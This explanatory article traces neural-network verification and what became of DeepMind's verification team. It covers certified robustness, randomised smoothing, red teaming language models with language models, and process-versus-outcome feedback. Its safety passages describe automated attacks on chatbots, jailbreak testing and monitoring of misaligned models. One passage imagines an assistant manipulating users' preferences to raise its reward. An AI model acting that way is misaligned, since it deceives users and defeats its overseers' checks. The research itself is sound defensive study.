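A harder test in the 2026 report used the certifiably trained networks in the last two rows of the accuracy table. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases, or 5%. Most of the failures were on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where 6.6% of images were left undecided for the seven-layer network and 14.3% for the wider one. If all of those images were robust, the networks' robust accuracy would be 72.6% and 74.6%, rather than the proven 66.0% and 60.3%, so these results don't show which network is more robust. At 2/255 the verifier limits progress, while at 8/255 it left only 1.3% undecided.

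Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2025, the judges counted 55 answers from SobolBox, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which no computer running a neural network uses. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one kind of hardware and satisfied it on another.

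### Transformers

Transformers have proved much harder to verify than convolutional networks. Splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases makes it linear, but an attention layer multiplies values that both depend on the input, and splitting the range of one usually leaves the product nonlinear. If two values are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product is between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives −1 to 1. When Shi and colleagues extended branch and bound to transformers, they also had to handle values that feed several nonlinear operations, because one split changes the bounds on all of those operations.

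Researchers have had to simplify the vision transformers used in the competition. These models have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 weights, and they classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. The specification is the usual one, with a radius of 1/255.

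These were the largest transformers in the 2025 and 2026 competitions whose specifications covered every pixel of an image. Some of the image generators also contain transformers and may be larger, but their guarantees cover only five inputs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing reaches far larger networks because it never looks inside them. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one:

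1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy with the existing network.
3. Return the most common answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a random noisy copy. If p is above ½, the result of the vote cannot change for any image within a straight-line distance of

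R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The formula comes from the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. If an attacker moves the image a distance δ, the network that loses the most votes is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of the votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which stays above ½ as long as δ is less than R. If p is 97.7% and σ is 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5.

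Nobody can measure p exactly, so the method counts a sample of votes and calculates a lower limit on p that holds with a chosen confidence. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.99993, so the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8σ.

In 2020 Dvijotham, Kohli and others at DeepMind extended the method to other kinds of noise and other kinds of change. They measured how far a change to the image moves the distribution of its noisy copies, using an f-divergence:

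D(ν‖ρ) = ∫ ρ(z) f(ν(z)/ρ(z)) dz.

Here ρ and ν are the distributions of copies around the original and the changed image, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The framework looks for the worst vote across all distributions within the permitted divergence of ρ, including distributions that no changed image would produce. This is another relaxation, and it turns the certificate into a convex problem that needs information about the votes but not the network.

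For f(t) = t ln t and normal noise, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). In the example, the vote can change only if the divergence reaches 1.21, so the certified distance is 0.39 instead of 0.5. Other choices of f give tighter bounds, and the framework also works for types of noise that Cohen's formula doesn't cover. The DeepMind group tested the framework on images and sound.

Most classifiers perform badly on very noisy images, which lowers p. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Dvijotham and others used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy and passed the result to an existing classifier, without retraining either network. On ImageNet they certified 71% accuracy at a distance of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Their classifier was a transformer with about 305 million weights, roughly 4,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition's CIFAR-10 benchmark.

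This guarantee is weaker than a proof about a network. It applies to the vote, and the underlying classifier may still have adversarial examples. In the standard setting, each image's certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the sample of votes was misleading. Certifying one image takes 100,000 runs of the classifier, compared with the equivalent of two for IBP.

The radius here also measures straight-line distance rather than the change to each value. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, each value changes by 0.0013, a third of one 1/255 step. The certificate therefore covers a large change to one pixel but not a change of 1/255 to every pixel.

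### Why size is not the whole obstacle

Mistral Large 4, an open language model released in 2026, has about 1 trillion weights, 59,000 times as many as DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network and 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

More computing power alone would not close this gap. Verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 has stayed near 35% for years. The networks are small enough to train in hours on one graphics processor, and the verifier can prove or disprove robustness for almost every image.

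Language models also lack an obvious equivalent of ε. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 100 million versions that differ in one token. Some of these change the meaning, so the answer should change too. The model also generates its reply one token at a time, and each token is fed back as input, so a proof about one step does not cover the whole reply.

The competition's chatbot benchmark avoids most of these problems by verifying a much smaller network. One of its two datasets contains questions from users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each question and used a separate language model to turn every paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they then drew the smallest box that contains all its lists. The verifier has to prove that a classifier with 4,000 weights gives the right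 label everywhere in that box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase could land outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply.

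## Where did the team and its work go after 2021?

Most of the group's members moved into language-model safety, medical AI and watermarking, and only a few kept working on proofs. A 2021 talk abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory still named the Robust and Verified AI team. *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists the team among Dvijotham's past work. Neither source mentions a formal closure, so the end of the programme is an inference from what its members did next.

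The table covers the seven members named in March 2019, plus Dathathri, Bunel and Welbl, who worked on later papers. The years are publication dates of work the person co-wrote. Someone with a dash may still have done other work in that area.

| Member | Language models | Medical AI | SynthID watermark | Verification since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 2019, 2021 | 2023, 2024 | Co-led images and text | – |
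| Dvijotham | – | 2023 | – | 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Gowal | – | 2024 | Co-led images | 2021 |
| Uesato | 2021, 2022 | – | – | 2021 |
| Qin | – | – | – | – |
| Stanforth | 2019 | 2023 | Thanked for help with text | 2021 |
| Huang | 2019, 2021, 2022 | 2023 | Text | – |
| Dathathri | 2021, 2022 | 2023 | Co-led text | 2021 |
| Bunel | – | – | Images | 2021 |
| Welbl | 2019, 2021, 2022 | 2023 | Text | – |

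The team's work on language models overlapped with its work on verifiers, which it was still developing when the first language-model paper appeared in 2019. Dvijotham left for the software company ServiceNow, where he founded an AI security research team. He is now back at Google DeepMind (the company's name since 2023), leading work on secure and trustworthy AI agents. ML Anthology's *Uesato, Jonathan* lists 11 papers, the latest from 2022, but doesn't show where he went afterwards. These author lists don't show what Qin did later either.

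### Fairness as a specification

In their March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues had named fairness as a property that training should enforce. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, turned one kind of fairness into a formula. They gave a language model the start of a sentence, such as "My friend is a baker, and we", and sampled 1,000 continuations. Then they changed "baker" to "accountant", sampled again, and used a classifier to score every continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The specification was

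W(P, P̃) < t for every permitted swap,

where P and P̃ are the distributions of scores before and after the swap and t is a chosen threshold. W is the Wasserstein distance. To calculate it here, take a cut-off between 0 and 1, find the difference between the two shares of continuations that score above it, and average this difference over all cut-offs. For GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, the distance between "baker" and "accountant" was 0.13, the same as if every continuation had scored 0.13 higher for the baker.

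Sampling thousands of continuations at every training step would take too much computation, so Huang and colleagues penalised differences between the model's internal values for the two versions of the prompt. One variant compared all of the information in the model's last two layers. The other compared only what a sentiment classifier extracted from those layers, which lets the model keep other differences between bakers and accountants.

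Human raters confirmed that the second variant reduced the bias. For "designer" and "accountant", the distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and for "Libya" and "Iceland" from 0.291 to 0.155. But the text also became less relevant to the prompt. In the occupation tests on a model trained on news, 17.9% of the original model's continuations were relevant by an automatic measure, compared with 8.4% under the strongest version of the second penalty. A model could satisfy the specification perfectly by ignoring the occupation, just as a classifier could be perfectly robust by always giving the same answer.

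Work on language models continued the group's practice of stating a condition that should hold across a set of permitted changes, but without proving that the condition held. Huang and colleagues measured bias on ten sentence templates per attribute and acknowledged that such tests are limited.

### Reducing toxic text

Kohli and four other people in the table (Welbl, Uesato, Dathathri and Huang) worked on *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They tried to stop a model with 1.4 billion weights from producing rude or hateful text. One method removed toxic documents from the training data, using scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Another filtered the output by generating up to four continuations and returning the first that a separate classifier rated safe, or the least toxic if none passed.

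The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations got a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong filtering they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic to be false alarms. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Further optimisation against the classifier might therefore have removed harmless text without making the model any less toxic.

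The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the documents and raised the model's loss to about that of a model a third of its size. Loss rose more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can hide this kind of bias. Suppose an output filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least a. Filtering then can't reduce any text's probability to less than a times its original value, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

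−(ln a) / n.

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about actresses would add at most 0.023 to the loss per token on a 200-token text. This model's average loss is about 2.4, so it would barely change even though the model had almost stopped producing such texts. The programme originally made the same criticism of test accuracy.

The classifier supplies the definition here, as the generative model did in the group's work on learned specifications, so its mistakes become part of the goal. In 2022, Uesato, Huang, Welbl and Dathathri also worked on *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, which aimed at more rigorous benchmarks.

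### Language models that attack language models

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a problem that Kohli's group had posed for agents, which is how to find failures before users do. None of the group's members co-wrote the paper (the Huang is Saffron Huang, not Po-Sen Huang). One co-author was Geoffrey Irving, who led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, according to AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022).

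In this method, a "red" language model writes questions, the target chatbot answers them, and a classifier flags offensive replies. The target and the red model were both versions of Gopher, which has 280 billion weights. Perez and colleagues started by asking the red model to continue a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

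They then used these successes to find more. In one method, the prompt included five earlier questions, chosen with probability proportional to

e^(10r),

where r is the classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.5. This raised the rate of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied as before.

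The most aggressive method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the red model for drawing offensive replies and penalised it for moving too far from its starting point. With a weak penalty, more than 40% of the questions got an offensive reply, but 78% of them exploited the same weakness by using the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

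The 2018 failure search involved a similar choice between exploiting the most dangerous cases and searching more widely. Neither the 3.7% nor the 40% estimates how often ordinary users would see an offensive reply, because the red model's questions aren't a sample of the questions users ask. Estimating that rate would require something like the weights used in importance sampling. Perez and colleagues also warned that the classifier can miss whole types of failure.

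They suggested removing bad training data and training the model to make its original harmful replies less likely, which resembles adversarial training. They also hoped red teaming could later find failures that more advanced systems might have. Researchers still build on the approach. *GPT-Red* (2026), which scales up automated red teaming through self-play, cites the paper.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

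In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked whether it is enough to reward a language model for correct answers. They compared outcome-based feedback, which checks only the final answer, with process-based feedback, which checks each step of the reasoning. They used a model with 70 billion weights and tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

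For each model, people checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers. The last column gives the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step. Some systems also used a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. These systems generated 96 solutions per problem and used the scores to choose one.

| Training | Reward model | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
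|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning | Trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Without a reward model, the two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made reasoning errors much more often. In one solution it wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total. The reasoning error rates are too noisy to rank the top systems with confidence. The best system's 3.4% could be anything from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

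The reward model in the last two rows was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Surprisingly, its judgements agreed more often with human labels for individual steps (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues thought that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warned that the result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

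In other fields, bad behaviour may improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, an action gets no extra reward for changing later judgements, so training doesn't encourage such tampering. The maths experiments didn't test this argument.

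Uesato and colleagues were most interested in errors that easy checks, such as checking the final answer, do not reveal. The group's pendulum experiment had shown a similar problem in 2019, when the network with the lower test error was the one whose predicted pendulum gained energy it should not have had.

### Watermarks, medicine and science

Robustness is again a central aim in SynthID, Google's system for invisibly marking AI-generated content. Google DeepMind (2023) credited Gowal and Kohli with leading the image version. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) lists Gowal, Bunel and Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi as core contributors. Rebuffi had worked on adversarial training with generated data. By 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

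A watermark is a small, deliberate change to an image that a detector can recognise later. It has to survive ordinary editing as well as attempts to remove it. As a specification, the aim would be

D(T(w(x))) = "watermarked" for every permitted alteration T,

where w adds the watermark to image x and D is the detector. This has the same form as the group's earlier requirement that a label stay the same for every small change. The permitted alterations are much harder to list, though, and can be far larger than 8/255 per pixel. The detector must also not respond to ordinary images, or it would satisfy the formula by calling everything watermarked.

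For text, SynthID leaves a statistical pattern by influencing the model's choice of words. Google DeepMind (2024) named Dathathri and Kohli as the project's leaders and Huang and Welbl as key contributors who helped start it. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, outside researchers Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tested whether attackers could detect, forge or remove the mark, a kind of testing that the 2018 work on weak attacks supports. Jovanović and Vechev had earlier worked on certified training.

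SynthID is a small part of Google DeepMind's AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives unit. Kohli founded and leads the unit and is also chief scientist of Google Cloud, according to his Google Research page, *Pushmeet Kohli*. The unit's work includes the protein-structure model AlphaFold and AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike Kohli's old group, which tried to verify neural networks themselves, AlphaProof uses a program to check each finished proof, so the result can be trusted even if nobody can prove anything about the network that found it.

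Kohli also published medical papers with former members of the group. Dvijotham and Stanforth worked on a system for deciding when to accept an AI's reading of a scan and when to defer to a clinician. On a retrospective UK breast-screening dataset, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the standard use of two readers, without missing more cancers. Huang, Dathathri and Welbl helped build a system that drafts chest X-ray reports.

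A third medical study, a 2024 paper listed on Sven Gowal's Google Research page, applied an idea from adversarial training almost directly. In 2021, Gowal and Rebuffi had used generated images to make classifiers more resistant to attacks. The 2024 study used diffusion models to generate extra training images for underrepresented patients and conditions, which made medical classifiers more accurate and fairer on data unlike their training set.

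### Verification after the programme

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) was the last verification paper by a large part of the group, with six of the ten people in the table as co-authors. Dvijotham continued with other collaborators. ML Anthology's *Dvijotham, Krishnamurthy* includes *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), which bounds the inputs that can lead to a given set of outputs, whereas verification usually bounds the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. A developer could use this to find every condition under which a controller might give a dangerous command.

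Krishnamurthy Dvijotham's dblp bibliography also lists *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024). Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. Success has a precise mathematical definition, which avoids the difficulty of specifying what counts as a cat or a toxic sentence. A 2025 paper also listed there certifies learning algorithms against attackers who keep altering the training data and adapt as the algorithm learns.

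On a web page from his time at ServiceNow, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham described the wider aim as mathematical guarantees on the worst-case behaviour of AI-powered systems. He was particularly concerned with agents that can see private information and act for a user, because nobody can anticipate everything an attacker might try. This is close to the original programme's goal, though the target of certification is now often a whole system or a learning process rather than one trained classifier.

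The group also left two public code libraries. The older one, interval-bound-propagation, trains networks with IBP in Google's TensorFlow. The newer one, jax_verify, covers a wider range of bounds, including dual and semidefinite methods, for networks written in JAX. Neither became the field's leading verifier, and tools from other groups took the top two places in the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions. The competition results don't show whether anyone still maintains DeepMind's libraries or uses them for teaching and research.

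### Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, who had all worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017, co-wrote it, but none of the ten people in the table did. The plan therefore has closer ties to the AGI safety team than to Kohli's.

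Shah and colleagues distinguished misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks that no single person or system causes. Most bugs of the kind described in the March 2019 post, such as an agent crashing a car on an unusual track, would count as mistakes. The researchers left mistakes out of the plan's scope because they expected testing and other standard safety engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely. They did recommend "shields" that verify the safety of an AI system's actions. These shields are the closest thing to formal verification in the plan's outline, although the outline doesn't specify a mathematical proof.

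The plan includes robust training, but with a different emphasis. To prevent misalignment, developers should first find ways to judge a model's behaviour well, with help from AI where people can't do this alone. They then use those judgements to train the model. Robust training here means working out which situations need such oversight so that the model behaves well in the rest. If this fails, monitoring and limits on access should contain a misaligned model, much as a company guards against an untrustworthy employee.

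Adversarial testing has a larger role. Models must resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safety training, and red teams must look for flaws in the defences. Shah and colleagues proposed giving these teams full knowledge of the defences, or weakening the defences during a test, because a real attacker may spend far more effort than the testers. They also wanted the testers to be independent of the people who built the defences. Researchers had drawn much the same lessons from the broken image defences of 2018.

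The plan gives less weight to research on general theoretical guarantees, because these may not be ready in time. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They also assumed that capabilities would grow without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test and revise their protections along the way.

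A developer can still make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the argument can use red-team results to show how hard those capabilities are to reach. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that more research is needed to estimate overall risk from that difficulty. This evidence is like what Kohli's group called empirical robust accuracy, which a stronger attack could still lower.

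## Why did the programme lose prominence?

Neural-network verification still exists as a field, but after 2021 it became less prominent in DeepMind's research and in work on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The two best-supported reasons are that nobody could write a formal specification for a general-purpose assistant and that the researchers moved to language models. Network size, lost accuracy and doubts about small pixel changes probably contributed too, but each explains less of the decline.

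### A field that carried on elsewhere

The verifiers' annual competition still takes place, and most of its tools come from universities. Some of its test problems come from industries that need strong evidence before they can use a neural network. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how much working life an aircraft component has left. Ladner and colleagues repeat the company's explanation that aviation authorities require high-assurance design and verification methods before they approve such products. Networks from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory predict settings for a power grid, and the verifier has to show that the predictions can't break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance.

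The best evidence for AI companies is a count of publications. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, by the one approach each fits best.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its weights) | 19 |
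| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 |
| Everything else | 9 |

The count starts after the programme ended, so it shows that formal proof had a small share but not whether that share had fallen. It may also be too low, because Delaney and colleagues included only work relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents, which probably rules out most proofs about small images. They also thought companies were especially likely to keep robustness research unpublished, since it could help attackers.

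For DeepMind itself, the decline is easier to see, since the group's joint work on verification ended in 2021.

### No formula for "helpful"

Kohli himself thought that deciding what to verify mattered more than the technical problem of verifying it. In his 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he explained that training examples only partially specify what the developer wants, because they cover only particular cases. A network can get every example right without having learned the intended behaviour.

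Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, had the same worry. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in February 2018 that specification seemed at first sight to be an unfixable obstacle to verification. As a partial solution, he suggested training a slow, reliable model of how a human overseer judges a system's behaviour, and using that model as the specification. It could be much slower than the system under test because it would never have to run in the finished product. Verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to the faster system.

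This moves the problem to the model of the overseer, as Christiano acknowledged. One reader also objected that verification usually has to consult the specification far more often than training does, which would take too much computation if each consultation is slow. The reply was that the extra work might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself uses most of the network's capacity. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

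Verification has survived in engineering, which is good evidence for this explanation. Power engineers can express what a grid must do as a formula. The power entering each point in the grid has to equal the power leaving it, and the flow along each line has to stay within its limits. The verifier can check a neural network against those rules. No comparable formula exists for "helpful" or "not deceptive".

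But the missing formula can't explain why the programme lost prominence when it did, because the formula was also missing when the programme began. Its absence also didn't rule out all proofs about language models. In 2019 the group wrote a precise condition for one kind of bias, and proving that a language model met even that narrow condition would have been new.

### Text, size and accuracy

Text has no obvious equivalent of ε, but the group still produced proofs for typos, synonyms and deleted words, so the fact that text is made of separate symbols did not in itself prevent verification. Those proofs worked because researchers could list the permitted edits. A chatbot's user writes the whole prompt and can say anything, and the correct response depends on what the prompt means. This open-endedness is the harder problem, and it is partly the specification problem again.

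Size is the most obvious explanation, since frontier models have thousands of times as many weights as the largest network in the verification competition. Christiano named complexity as the other main difficulty, but he thought verification might still work if developers train a network to be easy to verify and try to verify only an "easy" property that the network satisfies with room to spare.

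Certified training met the first of these conditions but not the second. Keeping a CIFAR-10 label constant under perturbations of up to 8/255 was very hard even for small networks, which suggests that bigger verifiers alone would not have kept the programme prominent.

Lost accuracy had already led the group to work on adversarial training. Delaney and colleagues also noted that robustness can lower a system's peak performance, but thought this was often worth accepting where mistakes are serious. Lost accuracy is a convincing reason for a developer to reject a certified image classifier. It explains less about language models, because there was no certified chatbot to compare with an ordinary one.

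### Staff and incentives

The movement of people fits the timing best. Most of the group had turned to other subjects by about 2021.

Commercial incentives also favoured training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but made chatbots much more useful. Delaney and colleagues considered this its largest benefit to companies. They listed safety by design as one of three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to pursue. They added that regulators may demand evidence of robustness for uses such as surgical robots and driverless cars. Such demands would help explain why an aerospace company takes part in the verification competition.

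The evidence is still circumstantial. It includes no budgets, and a researcher may leave a subject because progress has slowed, in which case the move is a result of the programme's decline rather than its cause. The two lines of work also overlapped for about two years.

### Were small pixel changes ever the right goal?

Some researchers had doubted the value of the main specification almost from the beginning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, an early researcher in the field, was one of its five authors.

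They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a real product or service to illustrate each case.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems normal to a person | A voicemail that makes a home assistant switch off an alarm |
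| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the usual research problem, which is closest to the first row, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by no more than ε. In the boxing example, viewers accept a cropped picture or a large border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. A spammer doesn't start from a given image. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot also has no fixed starting point and can write any prompt that requests them.

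A common justification for the research was that an attacker might alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but recognises fewer ordinary stop signs is therefore not obviously an improvement.

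They also argued that ε is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture with a sharp edge between black and white sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255, but few people would see the difference. Two altered images at the same mathematical distance from the original can also look very different from each other.

Gilmer and colleagues criticised only work that claims to improve security. Their criticism applies only partly to Kohli's group, which also wanted to prevent natural failures. But a proof about tiny pixel changes does not cover natural failures either when they are caused by, for example, a sign blowing over in the wind or a pedestrian wearing a shirt with a road sign printed on it.

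The group took the criticism seriously. Later in 2018, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues cited Gilmer's paper among several that questioned the practical value of this kind of robustness. They said the field had struggled to move beyond it because, when changes to an image are unlimited, a person has to judge what the image shows. They proposed simulated agents as a "valuable testbed" for doing so.

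In the March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues used the word "testbed" differently. They defended the pixel changes themselves as a testbed on which researchers could develop methods for more important specifications.

The testbed argument has held up fairly well for verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which was tested partly on DeepMind's networks, now runs on every benchmark in the competition, including those for power grids and aircraft. The argument has held up less well for training. Researchers spent years raising scores at the same radius on the same 10,000 test images, and those scores don't measure how well a classifier recognises a fallen sign.

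### Worst-case safety without the pixels

Researchers could reject the focus on small pixel changes and still support worst-case methods. Christiano thought these methods were essential for powerful systems because a single failure might do irreversible damage. He worried less about incompetence than about "malign" failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something actively harmful. He thought that an inability to prevent these failures reliably would cast serious doubt on whether machine learning could be made safe.

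He considered three families of methods: adversarial training, verification, and transparency (the study of what happens inside a model). Adversarial training has a basic limit, which he illustrated by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a system's Nth failure. Each failure would then take twice as long to find as the one before, so a thousandfold increase in search time would reveal only about ten more. Systems in use around the world will run for far longer than any test, so they will fail in ways that the testers missed.

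Christiano suggested improving on this with an idea that resembles the relaxations verifiers use, which include outputs that no real input could cause. A judge that recognises catastrophes would assess impossible situations as well as real ones, and the adversary could search among both. This would make the adversary's job easier and might avoid the need for a formula that defines a catastrophe. Christiano did not claim to know how to build such a judge.

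*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research Christiano mentored at OpenAI, developed this line of thought. It considered a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input once deployed. The adversary describes a kind of situation that might cause this, without having to construct the exact input. The standard for "acceptable" was also much looser than a full account of good behaviour, and only had to be strict enough that people could be happy with a model that always met it and scored well on average.

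Other researchers kept ordinary adversarial training but used it to prevent a different kind of failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguished low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where even one bad action may be too many. For high-stakes settings, they proposed generating examples on which a model fails and training it on them. Kohli's group had used a similar procedure, but mostly to keep a classifier's label unchanged.

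The original aim kept serious supporters after the favourite test case had lost some of its appeal. But these supporters mostly lacked the precise set of inputs and the formula to check that had made DeepMind's proofs possible.

### What developers rely on now

In 2026, developers mainly use tests, monitoring and safety cases to argue that a frontier model is safe, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues.

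Tests can be applied to any model that answers a prompt, without a mathematical description of what it should do, but they depend heavily on who designs them. Delaney and colleagues warned that a company has an incentive to write tests its own models will pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because companies may prefer testers whose standards are easier to meet. The researchers suggested that governments and charities fund some of the work.

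### Proving the output instead of the model

Interest in guarantees has since returned, but the focus has mostly shifted to how an AI system affects its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, set out a framework with three parts. A world model describes these effects mathematically, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

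A more limited version proves something about what an AI system produces rather than about the system itself. Suppose a language model writes a program to sort a list. Tests can try the program on a few thousand lists, but a proof can establish that, for every possible list, the output contains the same items in ascending order. The model may write the proof too, since a small, trusted program called a kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, whether through a mistake or an attempt to cheat.

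This avoids the difficulty that held back Kohli's group because, as with AlphaProof, nobody has to prove anything about the model itself. Dalrymple said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that a kernel also gives a training signal that is much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a program has to be correct in every case to earn the reward.

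The theorem still has to capture what the program is supposed to do. If the specification for the sorting program required only ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. A proof about one program also doesn't show what the model will do next. Even with the sorting theorem proved, the model might write insecure code elsewhere or mislead the person using it.

Proofs can also cover physical systems, using a certificate that is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller halves a robot arm's distance x from its target at every step. Let V = x². Each step cuts V to a quarter, so the arm must approach the target. V is called a Lyapunov function, and for complicated systems a neural network can learn one. Somebody then has to prove that the learned function falls everywhere it should. One benchmark in the verification competition sets this task for a drone,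 with a learned controller, a learned V and a small network that imitates the drone's motion. Network verification therefore remains part of the newer agenda, applied to networks with a few hundred weights.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. Nora Ammann has since taken over, and Dalrymple is now technical adviser.

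The original plan aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reported that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

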